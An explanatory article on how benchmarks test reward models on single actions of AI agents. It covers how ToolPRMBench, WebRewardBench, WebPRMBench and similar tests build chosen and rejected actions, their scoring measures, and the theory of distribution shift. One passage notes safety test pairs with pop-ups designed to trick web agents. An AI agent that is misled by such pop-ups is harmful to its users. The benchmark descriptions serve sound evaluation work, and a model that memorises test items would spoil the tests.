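# How benchmarks test reward models on single actions of AI agents

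## Reward models, agent trajectories and the form of a test case

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores another model's outputs. Developers use the scores to choose which of several outputs to use, or to train the other model to produce higher-scoring outputs. When the other model runs an AI agent, the outputs are actions, such as a search query, a click on a web page or a command that sends an email. A benchmark for this kind of reward model is a collection of single decisions. Each case contains a situation from an agent's run, an action that the benchmark's builders consider right and one or more that they consider wrong. The reward model passes a case if it scores the right action highest.

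Such a test is cheap because nobody has to run the agent. By contrast, *Web-Shepherd* (Kim, Chae et al., 2025) estimates that one tree search guided by the language model GPT-4o over the 812 tasks of WebArena, a test environment for web agents, costs about $14,000. But developers want to know whether the reward model helps an agent finish more tasks, and a test on isolated decisions measures that only indirectly.

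### Agents and trajectories

An agent here is a large language model running in a loop. The user gives an instruction, and the model writes an action in a fixed format. Software executes the action and returns the result, which the model reads before writing the next action. A tool-using agent calls other programs by giving a function's name and arguments. A web agent controls a browser with commands such as clicking on a numbered element, scrolling or typing. It sees the page as a screenshot, a text outline of the page's elements, or both. Neither kind of agent sees everything that matters. For example, the contents of a shop's database stay hidden until a page displays them, so some sensible actions only gather information.

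The model that chooses the actions is the policy. The record of one run is a trajectory: the instruction x, then each action a with the observation o that the environment returned. Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ToolPRMBench*, a benchmark for tool-using agents, define the history at step t as everything before the action under judgement:

hₜ = (x, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

A rollout is a trajectory that a policy produces by acting freely from start to finish. A golden trajectory is a reference trajectory known to complete the task, though others may complete it too.

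### Scoring outcomes and scoring steps

An outcome reward model (ORM) scores a whole trajectory by its result, and a process reward model (PRM) scores single steps. The distinction comes from work on mathematical problem solving. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) writes an ORM as p = ORM(q, x), where p is the probability that response x to question q has a correct final answer. A PRM predicts whether each intermediate step is correct. A trajectory's result does not always match the quality of its steps. In *CUARewardBench* (2025), a benchmark for agents that operate desktop software, annotators marked bad actions in successful trajectories and good actions in failed ones.

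It is less obvious what makes a single action correct. In mathematics a reader can check a step against the rules. An agent's action has no such rulebook, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes the point that its correctness has to come from an estimate of how the run will end. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing Before Acting*, write this down as the value of an action a in a context s:

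V(s, a) = Pr(task succeeds | s, a)

The formula does not specify which policy takes the remaining steps, and the choice of policy can change which action is best. For example, opening a spreadsheet's macro editor may be the best action if the policy writes macros well, but may lead to failure if it does not.

Step labels began in mathematics too. PRM800K, a dataset from 2023, holds some 800,000 human labels on the steps of model-written solutions. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a test of 3,400 solutions in which a model must locate the first incorrect step or report that there is none. It stops at the first error because later steps have no clear status. If a solution states x = 2 where x should be 3, the algebra that follows may be valid but still give a wrong result. The main score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed and on flawless solutions, so a model that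 never reports an error scores zero. Among solutions that reached the right answer, experts found a faulty step in 3.5% for grade-school problems and in 51.8% for the hardest set, Omni-MATH. *PRMBench* (2025), which draws on PRM800K, sorts errors into finer types. People score 83.8 on it, and one trained PRM, Skywork-PRM-7B, scores 65.1.

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye et al., 2026) explains why these tests do not carry over to agents. A mathematical solution is self-contained, and its mistakes are errors of calculation or logic. An agent's mistakes involve its environment. For example, it may accept a customer's claim without checking it, misread a tool's output or break a company rule. An agent also has to explore, so some of its actions achieve nothing without being errors, such as requesting a valid web address and getting a "not found" page. A label of right or wrong fits these actions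 badly. Some of an agent's actions, such as sending an email, also cannot be undone, whereas a solver can cross out a wrong line.

### What step scores are for

PRMs have three main uses for agents. In best-of-n search, the policy samples n candidates and the software keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Kim and colleagues, for example, sample five actions at every step and execute the top one. Tree search also keeps the other candidates, so the agent can return to an earlier page and try another branch. In reinforcement learning, the scores become part of the training signal. This addresses the credit assignment problem, which is that a single verdict at the end of a forty-step run gives little indication of which steps led to it.

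*Choosing Before Acting* uses a reward model for both selection and training. The policy proposes several tool calls, the reward model picks one, and after the run the step scores feed into the reward that updates the policy. Li and colleagues also give a reason not to rely on the policy's own ranking. At 49% of the fork points they examined (points where different tools followed the same context), the tool the policy ranked higher had a lower success rate than an alternative.

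In best-of-n and tree search, the reward model must score an action before it runs. This matters most for actions that cannot be undone, such as buying a non-refundable plane ticket, an example from Kim and colleagues. An outcome reward model can choose among eight solutions to a mathematics problem because the other seven can be discarded without consequence, but choosing among eight completed bookings is no use because the tickets have already been bought. The argument is weaker where developers can reset the environment after each attempt, which they cannot do on a live website. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) presents a benchmark with resettable environments and pairs of whole trajectories to compare.

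*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) presents a tree search designed around this problem. It separates safe actions, such as scrolling or opening a menu, from destructive ones, which change data on the server or in the browser's storage. If an executed action proves destructive, the program discards all earlier states and starts a new tree from the current page. It therefore postpones destructive actions, and when its queue of candidates grows too long, of the destructive actions it keeps only the one with the highest reward score. If the reward model scores the wrong action highest and the program executes it, the search cannot backtrack.

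Even ordinary mistakes are hard to undo. In a pilot analysis for *Choosing Before Acting*, Li and colleagues found that 95% of failed runs could not be recovered by backtracking one step, and 76% could not be recovered by backtracking four. Some of those runs may have gone wrong more than four steps earlier, and in others a call may have permanently altered the task. The figures do not separate these causes, but both are reasons to catch a bad action before it is executed.

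### The test case

A test case freezes one such moment. In ToolPRMBench it is a tuple of four parts:

(hₜ, aₜ⁺, aₜ⁻, mₜ)

Here hₜ is the history, aₜ⁺ is the chosen action, which the builders label correct, and aₜ⁻ is the rejected action, which they label wrong. mₜ is metadata about the tools, typically their names, descriptions and schemas. A schema lists the arguments that a tool accepts.

In an invented example, a user writes, "Move my dentist appointment to the same time on Friday, unless I already have something then." The history contains this request and the agent's calendar search for "dentist", which returned one event, number 41, on Thursday at three. The metadata describes one tool that searches events by word or time and another that changes an event and immediately notifies everyone invited. The test case compares two possible next actions. The chosen action is to search for events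 on Friday at three, and the rejected action is to move event 41 to that time. The rejected action has the right event, day and hour, and in many runs it would do no harm. It is wrong because the agent has not checked the user's condition, and the metadata shows that the change would immediately notify the clinic.

Evaluators can present a test case to a reward model in two ways. For general language models, the ToolPRMBench prompt lists the function descriptions, the history and two actions labelled Action1 and Action2, and the model replies with a short rationale and a choice. Other reward models score each action separately, and the evaluator compares the scores. Both procedures yield a relative judgement, so a pair with one good action cannot show what the reward model does when every candidate is bad, which happens in a search whenever the task is too hard for the policy.

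### Measures and what guessing earns

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model prefers the chosen action. A coin toss earns 50%.

Benchmarks for web agents often set one chosen action against four rejected ones. Kim and colleagues do so in WebRewardBench, the benchmark they published with their reward model, and *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) describes the same format for a later benchmark, WebPRMBench. With five candidates there is more than one way to keep score. Step accuracy is the share of steps at which the chosen action comes first of the five; WebPRMBench's users call the same quantity best-of-n accuracy. A random ranking puts the chosen action first one time in five, which gives 20%. Mean reciprocal rank gives partial credit: 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, averaged over all steps. Under random ranking each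 place is equally likely, so the expected value is

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) / 5 = 2.283 / 5 ≈ 45.7%

Trajectory accuracy is the strictest of these measures. It counts a task as correct only if the reward model ranks the chosen action first at every step, so random guessing succeeds on a four-step task with probability 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.

The choice of measure matters more than it may seem. Suppose a reward model always ranks the chosen action second, behind one attractive mistake.

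| Measure (one chosen, four rejected actions) | Random ranking | Chosen action always second |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 50% | 75% |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 45.7% | 50% |
| Step accuracy | 20% | 0% |
| Trajectory accuracy, four-step task | 0.16% | 0% |

This reward model does better than guessing on two measures. But in best-of-n search over the same five candidates, the software executes only the highest-scoring action, and this model would give a wrong action the highest score every time.

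Trajectory accuracy magnifies small differences when step accuracy is high. The larger version of Kim and colleagues' reward model reached 95.7% step accuracy on the WebArena part of WebRewardBench. It missed only three of the 69 steps, but its trajectory accuracy was 85.0%. Trajectory accuracy also depends on task length. If errors were independent, a reward model with 90% step accuracy would get about 73% of three-step tasks entirely right, but only about 35% of ten-step tasks. Trajectory accuracies from benchmarks with different task lengths are therefore not comparable.

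A judge can score below the level expected from guessing. On those same 69 steps, GPT-4o-mini, a small general language model working from text alone and without a checklist of subgoals, had a mean reciprocal rank of 34.4% and a step accuracy of 5.8%. It got four steps right, where a guesser would expect about fourteen, and bad luck is an unlikely explanation. Ties may be one reason. The model gave ratings from 1 to 5, and if the evaluator counts a tie for first place as a miss, a judge with coarse ratings can fall below chance. The source of the wrong answers may be another. Kim and colleagues sampled the rejected actions from three models, including GPT-4o-mini, so the test set contains mistakes that this model tends to make.

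### Plausible mistakes

Builders of these benchmarks want rejected actions of that kind, which they call "plausible". *CUARewardBench* gives the word a usable definition. An action is correct if it raises the probability of completing the task and incorrect if it lowers that probability. Actions that leave it unchanged are redundant, and the annotators mostly left them out because they do less harm and are hard to identify reliably. A key bad action is an incorrect action that greatly lowers the chance of success and that the policy is likely to take. *CUARewardBench* describes such actions as "appearing deceptively reasonable". A key good action greatly raises the chance of success, but the policy is unlikely to take it. The human annotators used these probabilities as a guide and picked the steps by judgement.

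The second condition keeps the test relevant. In the calendar example, a rejected action that deleted every event would be far more harmful than moving one appointment too early, and almost any reward model would score it low. But a competent policy would hardly ever propose it, so the reward model would hardly ever have to rule it out in best-of-n search. A benchmark full of such cases would produce high scores that are poor evidence of how well a reward model works in search.

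Plausibility in this sense depends on the policy as well as the action. A small model may often propose a mistake that a stronger one almost never makes, and a test built from the small model's mistakes will then be a poor guide to how well a reward model works with the stronger model. The source of the rejected actions therefore matters. ToolPRMBench takes them from policies in two ways. Offline sampling requests one action after a golden history without executing it, while online sampling lets the policy run the whole task and then extracts an error from the run. Both methods produce some label noise, the share of test cases whose label is wrong, because an action that departs from the golden trajectory may still be a good one.

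## Offline sampling: replacing one action on a correct path

Offline sampling takes a run that completed its task and replaces the action at one step with one sampled from a policy. Nobody executes the new action, so builders need only the record of the run, not a working environment. Li and colleagues produce part of ToolPRMBench this way. Builders of web benchmarks use the same idea with more wrong actions per step, and some developers have a language model write the errors instead of sampling them from a policy.

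### The procedure in ToolPRMBench

The procedure needs a golden trajectory for an instruction x. At each step t, Li and colleagues do the following:

1. They fix the golden history hₜᵍ, the part of the golden trajectory before step t. The superscript g marks whatever belongs to the golden trajectory.
2. They give this history to a policy π and take one action from it, ãₜ ~ π(· | hₜᵍ). The "~" means that ãₜ is a random draw from the actions the policy might choose after that history.
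3. They do not execute ãₜ. The environment stays unchanged, and step t + 1 starts from the golden history whatever the policy proposed at step t.
4. They compare ãₜ with the golden action aₜᵍ, using task-specific rules for the tool's name and key arguments. If the two actions are equivalent, they discard the step.
5. If the actions differ, the step becomes a candidate test case. The golden action is the chosen action aₜ⁺, and the policy's action is the rejected action aₜ⁻.

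Li's team then checks the candidates for wrong labels before admitting them to the benchmark.

In an invented example, a user writes, "Reorder two of the toner cartridges we bought in March, but send them to the Leeds office." The golden trajectory has three calls. The first finds the March order, which was for item TN-40 and went to address 12. The second looks up the Leeds office, which is address 7, and the third places the new order. The table shows each golden call beside the call that a policy proposed after the same history.

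| Step | Golden action | Policy's action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | find_order(item="toner", month="March") | find_address(office="Leeds") | The tools differ, so the step becomes a candidate |
| 2 | find_address(office="Leeds") | place_order(item="TN-40", quantity=2, address=12) | The tools differ, so the step becomes a candidate |
| 3 | place_order(item="TN-40", quantity=2, address=7) | place_order(item="TN-40", quantity=2, address=7, note="Toner") | The tool and key arguments match, so the builders discard the step |

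Step 2 is a good test case because the policy's mistake, reusing the address from the March order, is easy to make when the user asks for a repeat purchase. Nobody executed the call, so no cartridges went to the wrong office. Step 3 starts with the Leeds address in the history, although this policy did not look it up in step 2.

Step 1 makes a bad test case. The agent needs both the item and the address before it can place the order, and it can look up either one first. But the rule labels the policy's action wrong because it uses a different tool from the one on the correct path. The later check should remove this case.

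The number of candidates depends on how often the policy departs from the golden trajectory. If it departs at one step in ten, a hundred golden trajectories of five steps each will yield about fifty candidates. A stronger policy will yield fewer. The candidates also cover only decisions where the policy disagrees with the golden trajectory when all earlier steps were correct.

About a fifth of the cases in ToolPRMBench seem to come from this procedure. Li and colleagues took their tasks from four existing benchmarks for tool-using agents and chose a sampling method to suit each one. They name two of them, BFCL (the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard) and ToolSandbox, as interactive benchmarks on which they let the policy run freely. The offline cases therefore probably come from the other two: 118 from GTA, a benchmark for general tool agents, and 86 from ToolTalk, which tests tool use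 in conversation. Together they make up a larger share of the test set, 204 of 445 cases, because the team set aside 542 cases from BFCL and ToolSandbox to train its own reward models.

### Web benchmarks: four wrong actions for each right one

The golden actions in WebRewardBench come from people. Kim and colleagues took 707 of its 776 steps from Mind2Web, a dataset of expert demonstrations on websites. WebArena has no such demonstrations, so they recorded the other 69 steps themselves. The benchmark covers 220 tasks, with an average of about 3.5 steps each.

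For each step, Kim's team sampled four rejected actions from three models (GPT-4o-mini and the 7-billion- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen-2.5-VL). They used rules to remove actions that might also have worked, then checked the rest by hand. Four rejected actions make the test more like best-of-n search, because the reward model has to rule out several mistakes in the same situation. Those mistakes may still resemble one another, since all three models produced a similar mix of action types, with clicks the most common.

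The expert demonstrations record people's actions but not their reasons. Web agents usually write a short rationale before each action, and many reward models take it as input, so Kim and colleagues had a language model add rationales to the experts' actions afterwards. The model was given the expert's action before it wrote the rationale, whereas an agent writes its rationale while still deciding what to do.

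Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WebArbiter*, present a larger benchmark in the same format, WebPRMBench. It has 1,150 states, spread over four environments:

- 707 states come from Mind2Web.
- 212 come from WorkArena, which consists of office tasks in business software.
- 201 come from WebArena.
- 30 come from AssistantBench, which sets open-ended tasks on real websites.

They report that the chosen actions come from agents rather than people. They started with AgentRewardBench, which contains over a thousand web agent runs that experts had labeled as successful or unsuccessful, and selected the successful runs with the fewest steps. Annotators then checked that every action made progress and edited any run with a detour to recover the shortest valid path.

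This account may not apply to the Mind2Web states. There are 707 of them, the same number as in WebRewardBench, which suggests that Zhang and colleagues reused the older benchmark's states and its human demonstrations. If so, more than 60% of the states in WebPRMBench also appear in WebRewardBench. A reward model that does well on both would have been tested twice on many of the same states, so its second score would add less evidence than it appears to.

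Zhang's team sampled the rejected actions from at least ten models in the Qwen, Llama, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini families, a wider pool than WebRewardBench used. The benchmark is therefore less likely to consist of mistakes peculiar to one model. The team then kept only actions that were clearly invalid or made no progress. This makes the labels more reliable, but it may also remove subtle mistakes, such as ordering to the old address in the toner example, which is a valid call and appears to make progress.

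The mix of action types also differs between right and wrong actions. Clicks make up 70.3% of the chosen actions and 77.5% of the rejected ones, while typing into a field makes up 20.3% and 8.3%. Zhang and colleagues consider the two distributions close enough that an action's type doesn't reliably show whether it is correct. That is fair for clicks but not for typing, which is more than twice as common among the chosen actions.

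### Pairs of model answers

A chosen action from a person or an edited run may differ in style from a rejected action from a model. In *Agent-RewardBench*, Men, Jin and colleagues (2025) avoid this by taking both actions in each pair from models. (Their benchmark is unrelated to the similarly named collection of runs that Zhang's team used.) Men's team gave ten models the same prompt at a step from an existing dataset and used the dataset's annotations to sort the answers into correct and incorrect. They dropped any prompt that all the models got right or all got wrong. For the remaining prompts they drew ten pairs at random, each with one correct and one incorrect answer.

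Men's team then filtered the pairs by difficulty. Three small models judged every pair twice, once with the answers in each order, and the team kept pairs that were moderately hard or very hard for these models. Three graduate students then removed pairs with wrong labels. These two rounds of filtering reduced 1,443 pairs to 1,136.

The selection excludes any decision that all ten models get wrong, because there is no correct model answer to put in the pair. It also affects the three small models, which are among those that Men and colleagues later evaluate. They score lower than they would on an unfiltered set, because the team favoured pairs that these models got wrong.

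Not all of the pairs compare actions. In the 299 perception pairs, the task may be to draw a box around a "sign in" link or name the objects in a kitchen. Another 182 pairs concern safety, including pop-ups designed to trick a web agent. The other 655 concern planning: 259 come from web navigation, 247 from embodied tasks such as driving or playing Minecraft, and 149 from travel planning. This mixture may explain why Men and colleagues present the evaluation of single steps as a main feature of their benchmark, while Li and colleagues list the benchmark as lacking that feature. The description fits the web navigation pairs well but the travel planning pairs less well, since an itinerary is the whole answer to the task.

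### Labels from simulated continuations

All of these benchmarks depend on a reference answer for each step. Miao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Virtual Agent Learning and Reasoning*, need one only for the end of the task. They use a tree search in which an agent takes a step and then continues to the end of the task N times. They compare the final action of each continuation with the known correct one. The share that match is the step's "odds of success":

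OSᵢ = (continuations from step i that end correctly) / N

The score estimates the value V(s, a) when the simulated agent takes the remaining steps. If that agent is weak, a good action may get a low score.

Two more scores come from the same simulations. Efficiency measures how much closer the step brings the agent to the end:

Eᵢ = (Lenᵢ₋₁ − Lenᵢ) / Len₀

Here Lenᵢ is the average number of steps remaining after step i, and Len₀ is the average number remaining at the start. Helpfulness divides the credit for a result among the steps that led to it, so a step in a short successful run gets more credit than a step in a long one. GPT-4o assigns the last two scores by judging, yes or no, whether the step is relevant to the task and whether it follows coherently from the previous step.

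Miao and colleagues give the example of a three-step task whose second step leads to a correct ending in two of three continuations, so the step's odds of success are 2/3. The average number of remaining steps falls from two to one, out of an original three, so its efficiency is 1/3. Its helpfulness is also 1/3, because the three steps share the credit equally. It scores the maximum of 1 for both relevance and coherence.

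The team applied this method to web, Android, Linux and Windows tasks and collected about 110,000 annotated items. It used 78,000 for training and put 32,000 into a test set, SRMEval, which the paper describes as manually selected.

Unlike in offline sampling, the agent executes its actions and continues from the results. This avoids one of offline sampling's faults. In the toner example, looking up the address first would score as well as looking up the order first, since both lead to a correct purchase. But the simulations take far more compute than comparing two function calls, and the estimates are coarse when there are few continuations. With three continuations, for instance, the estimated chance of success can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. For relevance and coherence, a reward model scores well if it agrees with GPT-4o, even when GPT-4o is wrong.

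### Errors written to order

A builder can also skip the sampling and ask a language model to invent a mistake. Li and colleagues did this to create training data for reward models, because collecting pairs from real runs is expensive. Their prompt gives the model a complete golden trajectory, the tool descriptions and a type of error. The model must pick one step where an agent would be likely to go wrong and write a mistaken version of it. The prompt's examples of mistakes are a wrong tool, wrong parameters, invented information and a badly formatted response. The model returns the history up to that step, the original action as chosen, the mistaken version as rejected, and a short explanation of why the error is plausible.

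Suppose the builders instruct the language model to put wrong parameters in the toner trajectory. It might change the quantity in step 3 from 2 to 20. The label is almost certainly right, since the user asked for two. Labels are less certain with sampling, because the policy may produce a correct action that the builders did not foresee. The builders can also choose the mix of errors and get an error from every trajectory, even those on which current policies rarely make mistakes. But a policy will seldom order 20 when the user has just asked for two. A reward model could learn to catch this error and still miss the reused address.

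The training set that Kim and colleagues built for their own reward model falls between the two methods. Most of its rejected actions come from policies, but the team also had GPT-4o-mini generate wrong actions that differed from the chosen one. These come from a real model, but it was asked for wrong actions rather than to complete the task.

To test whether written errors are useful for training, Li and colleagues inserted them into golden trajectories from GTA and ToolTalk and trained two reward models on the resulting pairs. Both models start from Qwen3-4B, a small open language model. ToolPRM-Base learns from labelled examples to pick the better of two actions. ToolPRM-GRPO learns by reinforcement. It generates several chains of reasoning, each ending in a choice, and training strengthens those that end in the right one.

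On GTA, both models improved by more than 22% relative to their earlier scores. On ToolTalk, ToolPRM-Base got slightly worse and ToolPRM-GRPO improved marginally. Li and colleagues conclude that the value of synthetic errors depends strongly on the task and environment, and that realistic and varied errors are still difficult to write.

The 22% gain on GTA is relative, so it is hard to interpret without knowing the starting score. The baseline must have been lower than the 84.7% that ToolPRM-GRPO scores on GTA in the paper's main results, because a 22% gain on that would exceed 100%. If the baseline was ToolPRM-Base, which scores 38.1% in the main results, the gain would raise its score to about 46%, still below the 50% expected from random guessing.

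It is also unclear what the models learned. The team's other training data came from BFCL and ToolSandbox, so the synthetic pairs may have helped just by introducing GTA's tools and tasks. They may also have included golden actions that the test labels as chosen. All of the GTA cases in ToolPRMBench are test cases, and although Li and colleagues made sure that no instruction appeared in both their main training data and the test set, they mention no such precaution for the synthetic pairs. Both explanations apply to ToolTalk too, however, and the models gained almost nothing there. Testing whether the errors themselves were useful would require training a second pair of models on the same GTA trajectories, with errors sampled from a policy.

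### Do written errors resemble real ones?

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *GAIA*, argue that artificial errors are a poor basis for training critics for agents that operate phones and computers through the screen. A critic is a reward model that judges a proposed action before the agent executes it. According to Wang's team, developers have often made negative examples by simple methods, such as clicking at a random point on the screen, substituting an action from another task or cutting a run short. Real agents do not make mistakes in this way, so a critic trained on such examples does not learn to recognise the mistakes they do make.

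The argument is convincing for random clicks. Many land on an empty part of the screen or on something unrelated to the task, so a critic can reject them without understanding the task. A real agent is more likely to click a button that looks right but is wrong. The argument is weaker against ToolPRMBench, which prompts a language model for a mistake that a model would be likely to make. But the result is still a language model's guess about how agents fail.

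Men and colleagues sorted 50 of their rejected answers by type of error, which gives some evidence about real failures. They found misunderstandings of the task, invented content, wrong actions, unclear descriptions, and answers that left out a necessary step or repeated an earlier one. The examples in the ToolPRMBench prompt cover invented content and wrong actions fairly well, but none describes an omitted or repeated step. A benchmark builder could request one by changing the type of error in the prompt.

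Wang and colleagues use real agents' errors instead. They had two versions of UI-TARS, an agent for graphical interfaces, propose actions at the recorded steps of two datasets of phone tasks. They compared each proposal with the recorded action and kept the matches as positive examples, whereas Li's team discarded them. This gave them about 270,000 labelled actions, roughly half of them correct. In a second round, the critic chose among eight proposals at each step, and the team added some 80,000 of the resulting actions to the training data. The errors in this round are harder to detect because the first critic had missed them.

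The matching rule limits how realistic these errors can be. Wang's team counts a click as correct if it lands within 14% of the screen distance from the recorded click. On a crowded screen, that area may include a neighbouring button. Some near misses, which are among the most natural errors for such an agent, therefore become positive examples.

The first critic raised the success rate of the older UI-TARS agent from 58.2% to 67.5% on tasks from one of the datasets, AndroidControl, when the agent received only the overall instruction. Real errors are evidently useful for training, but showing that they work better than written errors would require comparing two critics that differ only in the source of their negative examples. The GTA result suggests that written errors can help on some tasks, but the ToolTalk result suggests that they don't do so reliably.

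### One error after a clean history

Offline sampling gives a controlled comparison because both actions follow the same correct history. If the reward model ranks the rejected action higher, it has misjudged that step, and no earlier mistake in the run can explain the result. The builders also know exactly where the error is because they chose the step, so they do not need an annotator to search a failed run for it.

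The same control keeps situations that follow an agent's mistake out of the test. Suppose an agent in the toner example sends the order to address 12 and receives a confirmation showing the wrong address. A good next action would be to cancel the order or correct the address, and a bad one would be to tell the user that the cartridges are on their way to Leeds. A reward model that can tell these apart would be valuable. But no correct run of this task contains a misdirected order, so the golden history never leads to that confirmation, and builders can't obtain this test case by querying more policies at each step.

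Kim and colleagues found a problem of this kind when they used their reward model to guide a live agent. In the 30 successful and 30 failed runs they examined, one of the most frequent sources of error was that the reward model misinterpreted the current page, often because it failed to account for what the agent had already done, and the agent then repeated actions unnecessarily. Offline sampling can test part of this, because if a policy proposes to repeat the last golden action, the repetition becomes a rejected action. It cannot test whether the reward model detects that the agent has already repeated itself three times and should try something else. WebPRMBench is especially unlikely to contain such a history, since its annotators removed detours from the runs.

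The histories in these tests are also short. WebRewardBench averages three and a half steps per task. In the training data that Kim's team collected from human annotators, the median was about five steps for easy tasks, nine for medium ones and twenty for hard ones. A reward model guiding an agent through a hard task would judge most actions after histories longer than nearly any in the benchmark.

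## Online sampling: taking the error from a full run

In online sampling, the rejected action comes from a complete run in which the environment executed every action the policy took. Mistakes in such a run can affect later steps, so Li and colleagues present the method as a way to capture failures that develop over several steps. Their test cases capture these failures only in part, because each one stops just before the first mistake takes effect.

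### The procedure in ToolPRMBench

For each instruction x from BFCL or ToolSandbox, Li and colleagues do the following:

1. They let the policy act from start to finish. This gives a rollout of actions â₁, â₂, … and observations ô₁, ô₂, …, where the hat marks whatever came from the policy's own run.
2. They score the finished run with the source benchmark's own check of the outcome, and keep only the failed runs.
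3. They give an annotator, which is a language model, the instruction, the failed run, the tool descriptions and a golden reference. The reference is either a full golden trajectory or a set of milestones, the intermediate results that a successful run must reach.
4. The annotator names the first incorrect step, k, and writes a corrected action āₖ for it.
5. They cut the run at step k. The history ĥₖ is everything before that step, the chosen action is āₖ, and the rejected action is the policy's own âₖ.

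In the annotator's prompt for ToolSandbox, a step is incorrect if it uses the wrong tool or wrong parameters, gives the user an incorrect reply, skips a milestone, or reaches milestones out of order.

The annotator has to work out the correction from the point the policy has reached, because the golden action with the same step number may not be the right one. In the toner example, suppose the policy first looks up the Leeds office, which is harmless, and then tries to place the order with a made-up item number. The golden action at step 2 is to look up the Leeds office, which the policy has already done, so the right correction is to find the March order. The annotator must also name a mistake in every run it receives. By contrast, *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) presents a test of finding the first mistake that includes correct runs, where the right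 answer is that there is none.

### A file-copying example

Li and colleagues illustrate the benchmark with a case from BFCL. The user asks the agent to find files with "test" in their names, and the agent does so correctly with the find tool. The user then asks it to copy the images and text files among them into a directory called backup_tests. The policy calls cp, the copying tool, with the files' paths.

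The rejected action would work on an ordinary Unix system, but it is invalid here because this version of cp accepts only a source and a destination in the current working directory. The chosen action first calls cd to change the working directory. It copies nothing, whereas the rejected action appears to finish the job. A reward model that relies on its general knowledge of Unix commands will probably prefer the rejected action, but one that takes account of the tool description should not.

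This is a good test of whether a reward model uses the metadata, but a weak example of a multi-step failure, because everything in the history is correct and the error is a single call. Offline sampling would have produced the same case from a golden trajectory that contained the cd call, if a policy had proposed cp at that point.

### Histories from the policy's own path

Online sampling changes the history, which now contains the policy's own calls in the order it made them. The history may include an unnecessary search or an unusual way of getting the same information.

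This removes one source of wrong labels, harmless departures from the golden trajectory. If a policy in the toner example looks up the Leeds office first, the environment executes the lookup and the policy continues. If the policy then completes the purchase, Li's team discards the run and nobody labels the lookup. If it fails later, the annotator might still mistake the lookup for the first error, but it has the rest of the run, which shows that the lookup did no harm.

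Online histories are also closer to the ones a reward model is given in use. A repeated but harmless search breaks none of the ToolSandbox rules, so it can remain in the history of an online case. Kim and colleagues found that their own reward model often failed to account for what the agent had already done, and such a case can test for this weakness.

### Distribution shift

The theoretical reason for using the policy's own histories comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert. The training data cover only situations the expert reached. Once the program makes a mistake, it may reach situations the expert never did, where it is more likely to make another mistake. This mismatch between the situations in training and in use is called distribution shift.

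Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how much damage it can do. Let π* be the expert, π the learner and T the number of steps in a run. J is the total cost of a run, where each step costs between 0 and 1. If the learner departs from the expert's choice with average probability ε in situations that the expert reaches, then

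J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

One factor of T appears because the learner is expected to make Tε mistakes along the expert's path, and the other because a single mistake may spoil up to T steps. With an error rate of 1% and twenty steps, the learner makes an average of 0.2 mistakes on the expert's path, but these could spoil an average of up to 4 steps.

This is a worst case, but some problems do show quadratic growth. Ross and colleagues cite one in which a model predicts a sequence item by item. If the model errs 1% of the time when the previous item is correct, their formula gives about 1.9 expected mistakes in twenty items when it has to use its own previous output. The expected number would be 0.2 if errors did not carry over.

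The result improves if ε is the error rate in situations that the learner itself reaches:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

The term u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If even the expert can't repair the mistake, u may be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before. For a tool-using agent, u is small for a badly worded search and large for a non-refundable booking.

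Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), follows from this. In each round, the learner acts, the expert supplies the right action for every situation the learner reached, and the learner retrains on all the data collected so far. DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and playing Super Mario Bros.

Later theory qualifies both halves of the argument, showing that how much mistakes compound depends on the task and the learner. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, quadratic growth in error is unavoidable even for a learner that can consult the expert as it acts. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) proves that the error from plain copying need not grow with the length of the run under certain conditions, including that the expert is deterministic and the learner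 can represent its policy.

In best-of-n search, the reward model chooses which of the policy's proposed actions the agent executes, so the two act as a single policy and the argument applies to them. Accuracy measured only on golden histories gives the reward model's error rate in situations the expert reached, which is not enough to rule out quadratic growth in error.

ToolPRMBench's online cases only partly correct this. Their histories come from a policy, but the tested reward model was not guiding it. More importantly, the second factor of T comes from the steps after a mistake, and each history ends before those steps begin. A benchmark modeled on DAgger would label every step of the run, including those after a mistake.

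### What the cut leaves out

An online history contains no step that the annotator recognised as wrong, but it may contain unlabelled errors that the annotator missed.

In the toner example, a rollout may well contain an order sent to the wrong office and its confirmation, which no golden trajectory contains. But the annotator marks the order as the first error, and the builders discard the confirmation and everything after it. As in offline sampling, the benchmark therefore doesn't test whether a reward model can judge what to do after the mistake.

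Taking only the first error from each failed run discards any later mistakes. The first error may not be why the run failed. For example, an agent might get an error message from cp, switch to cd, copy the files successfully and then fail on an unrelated request. The annotator would correctly label the cp call an error, but the benchmark would leave out the mistake that made the run fail.

*AndroidFlux* (Lim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much a first error matters. The team restored Android devices to the moment just before or just after the first error in a recorded run and let a range of agents continue. When the error came after three or fewer steps, agents that started before it succeeded 8.8 percentage points more often than agents that started after it. When it came after seven or more steps, the difference was 3.4 points. These errors lowered the chance of success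 but seldom decided whether an agent succeeded. The team studied only errors that an agent could recover from, so the figures leave out the most damaging ones.

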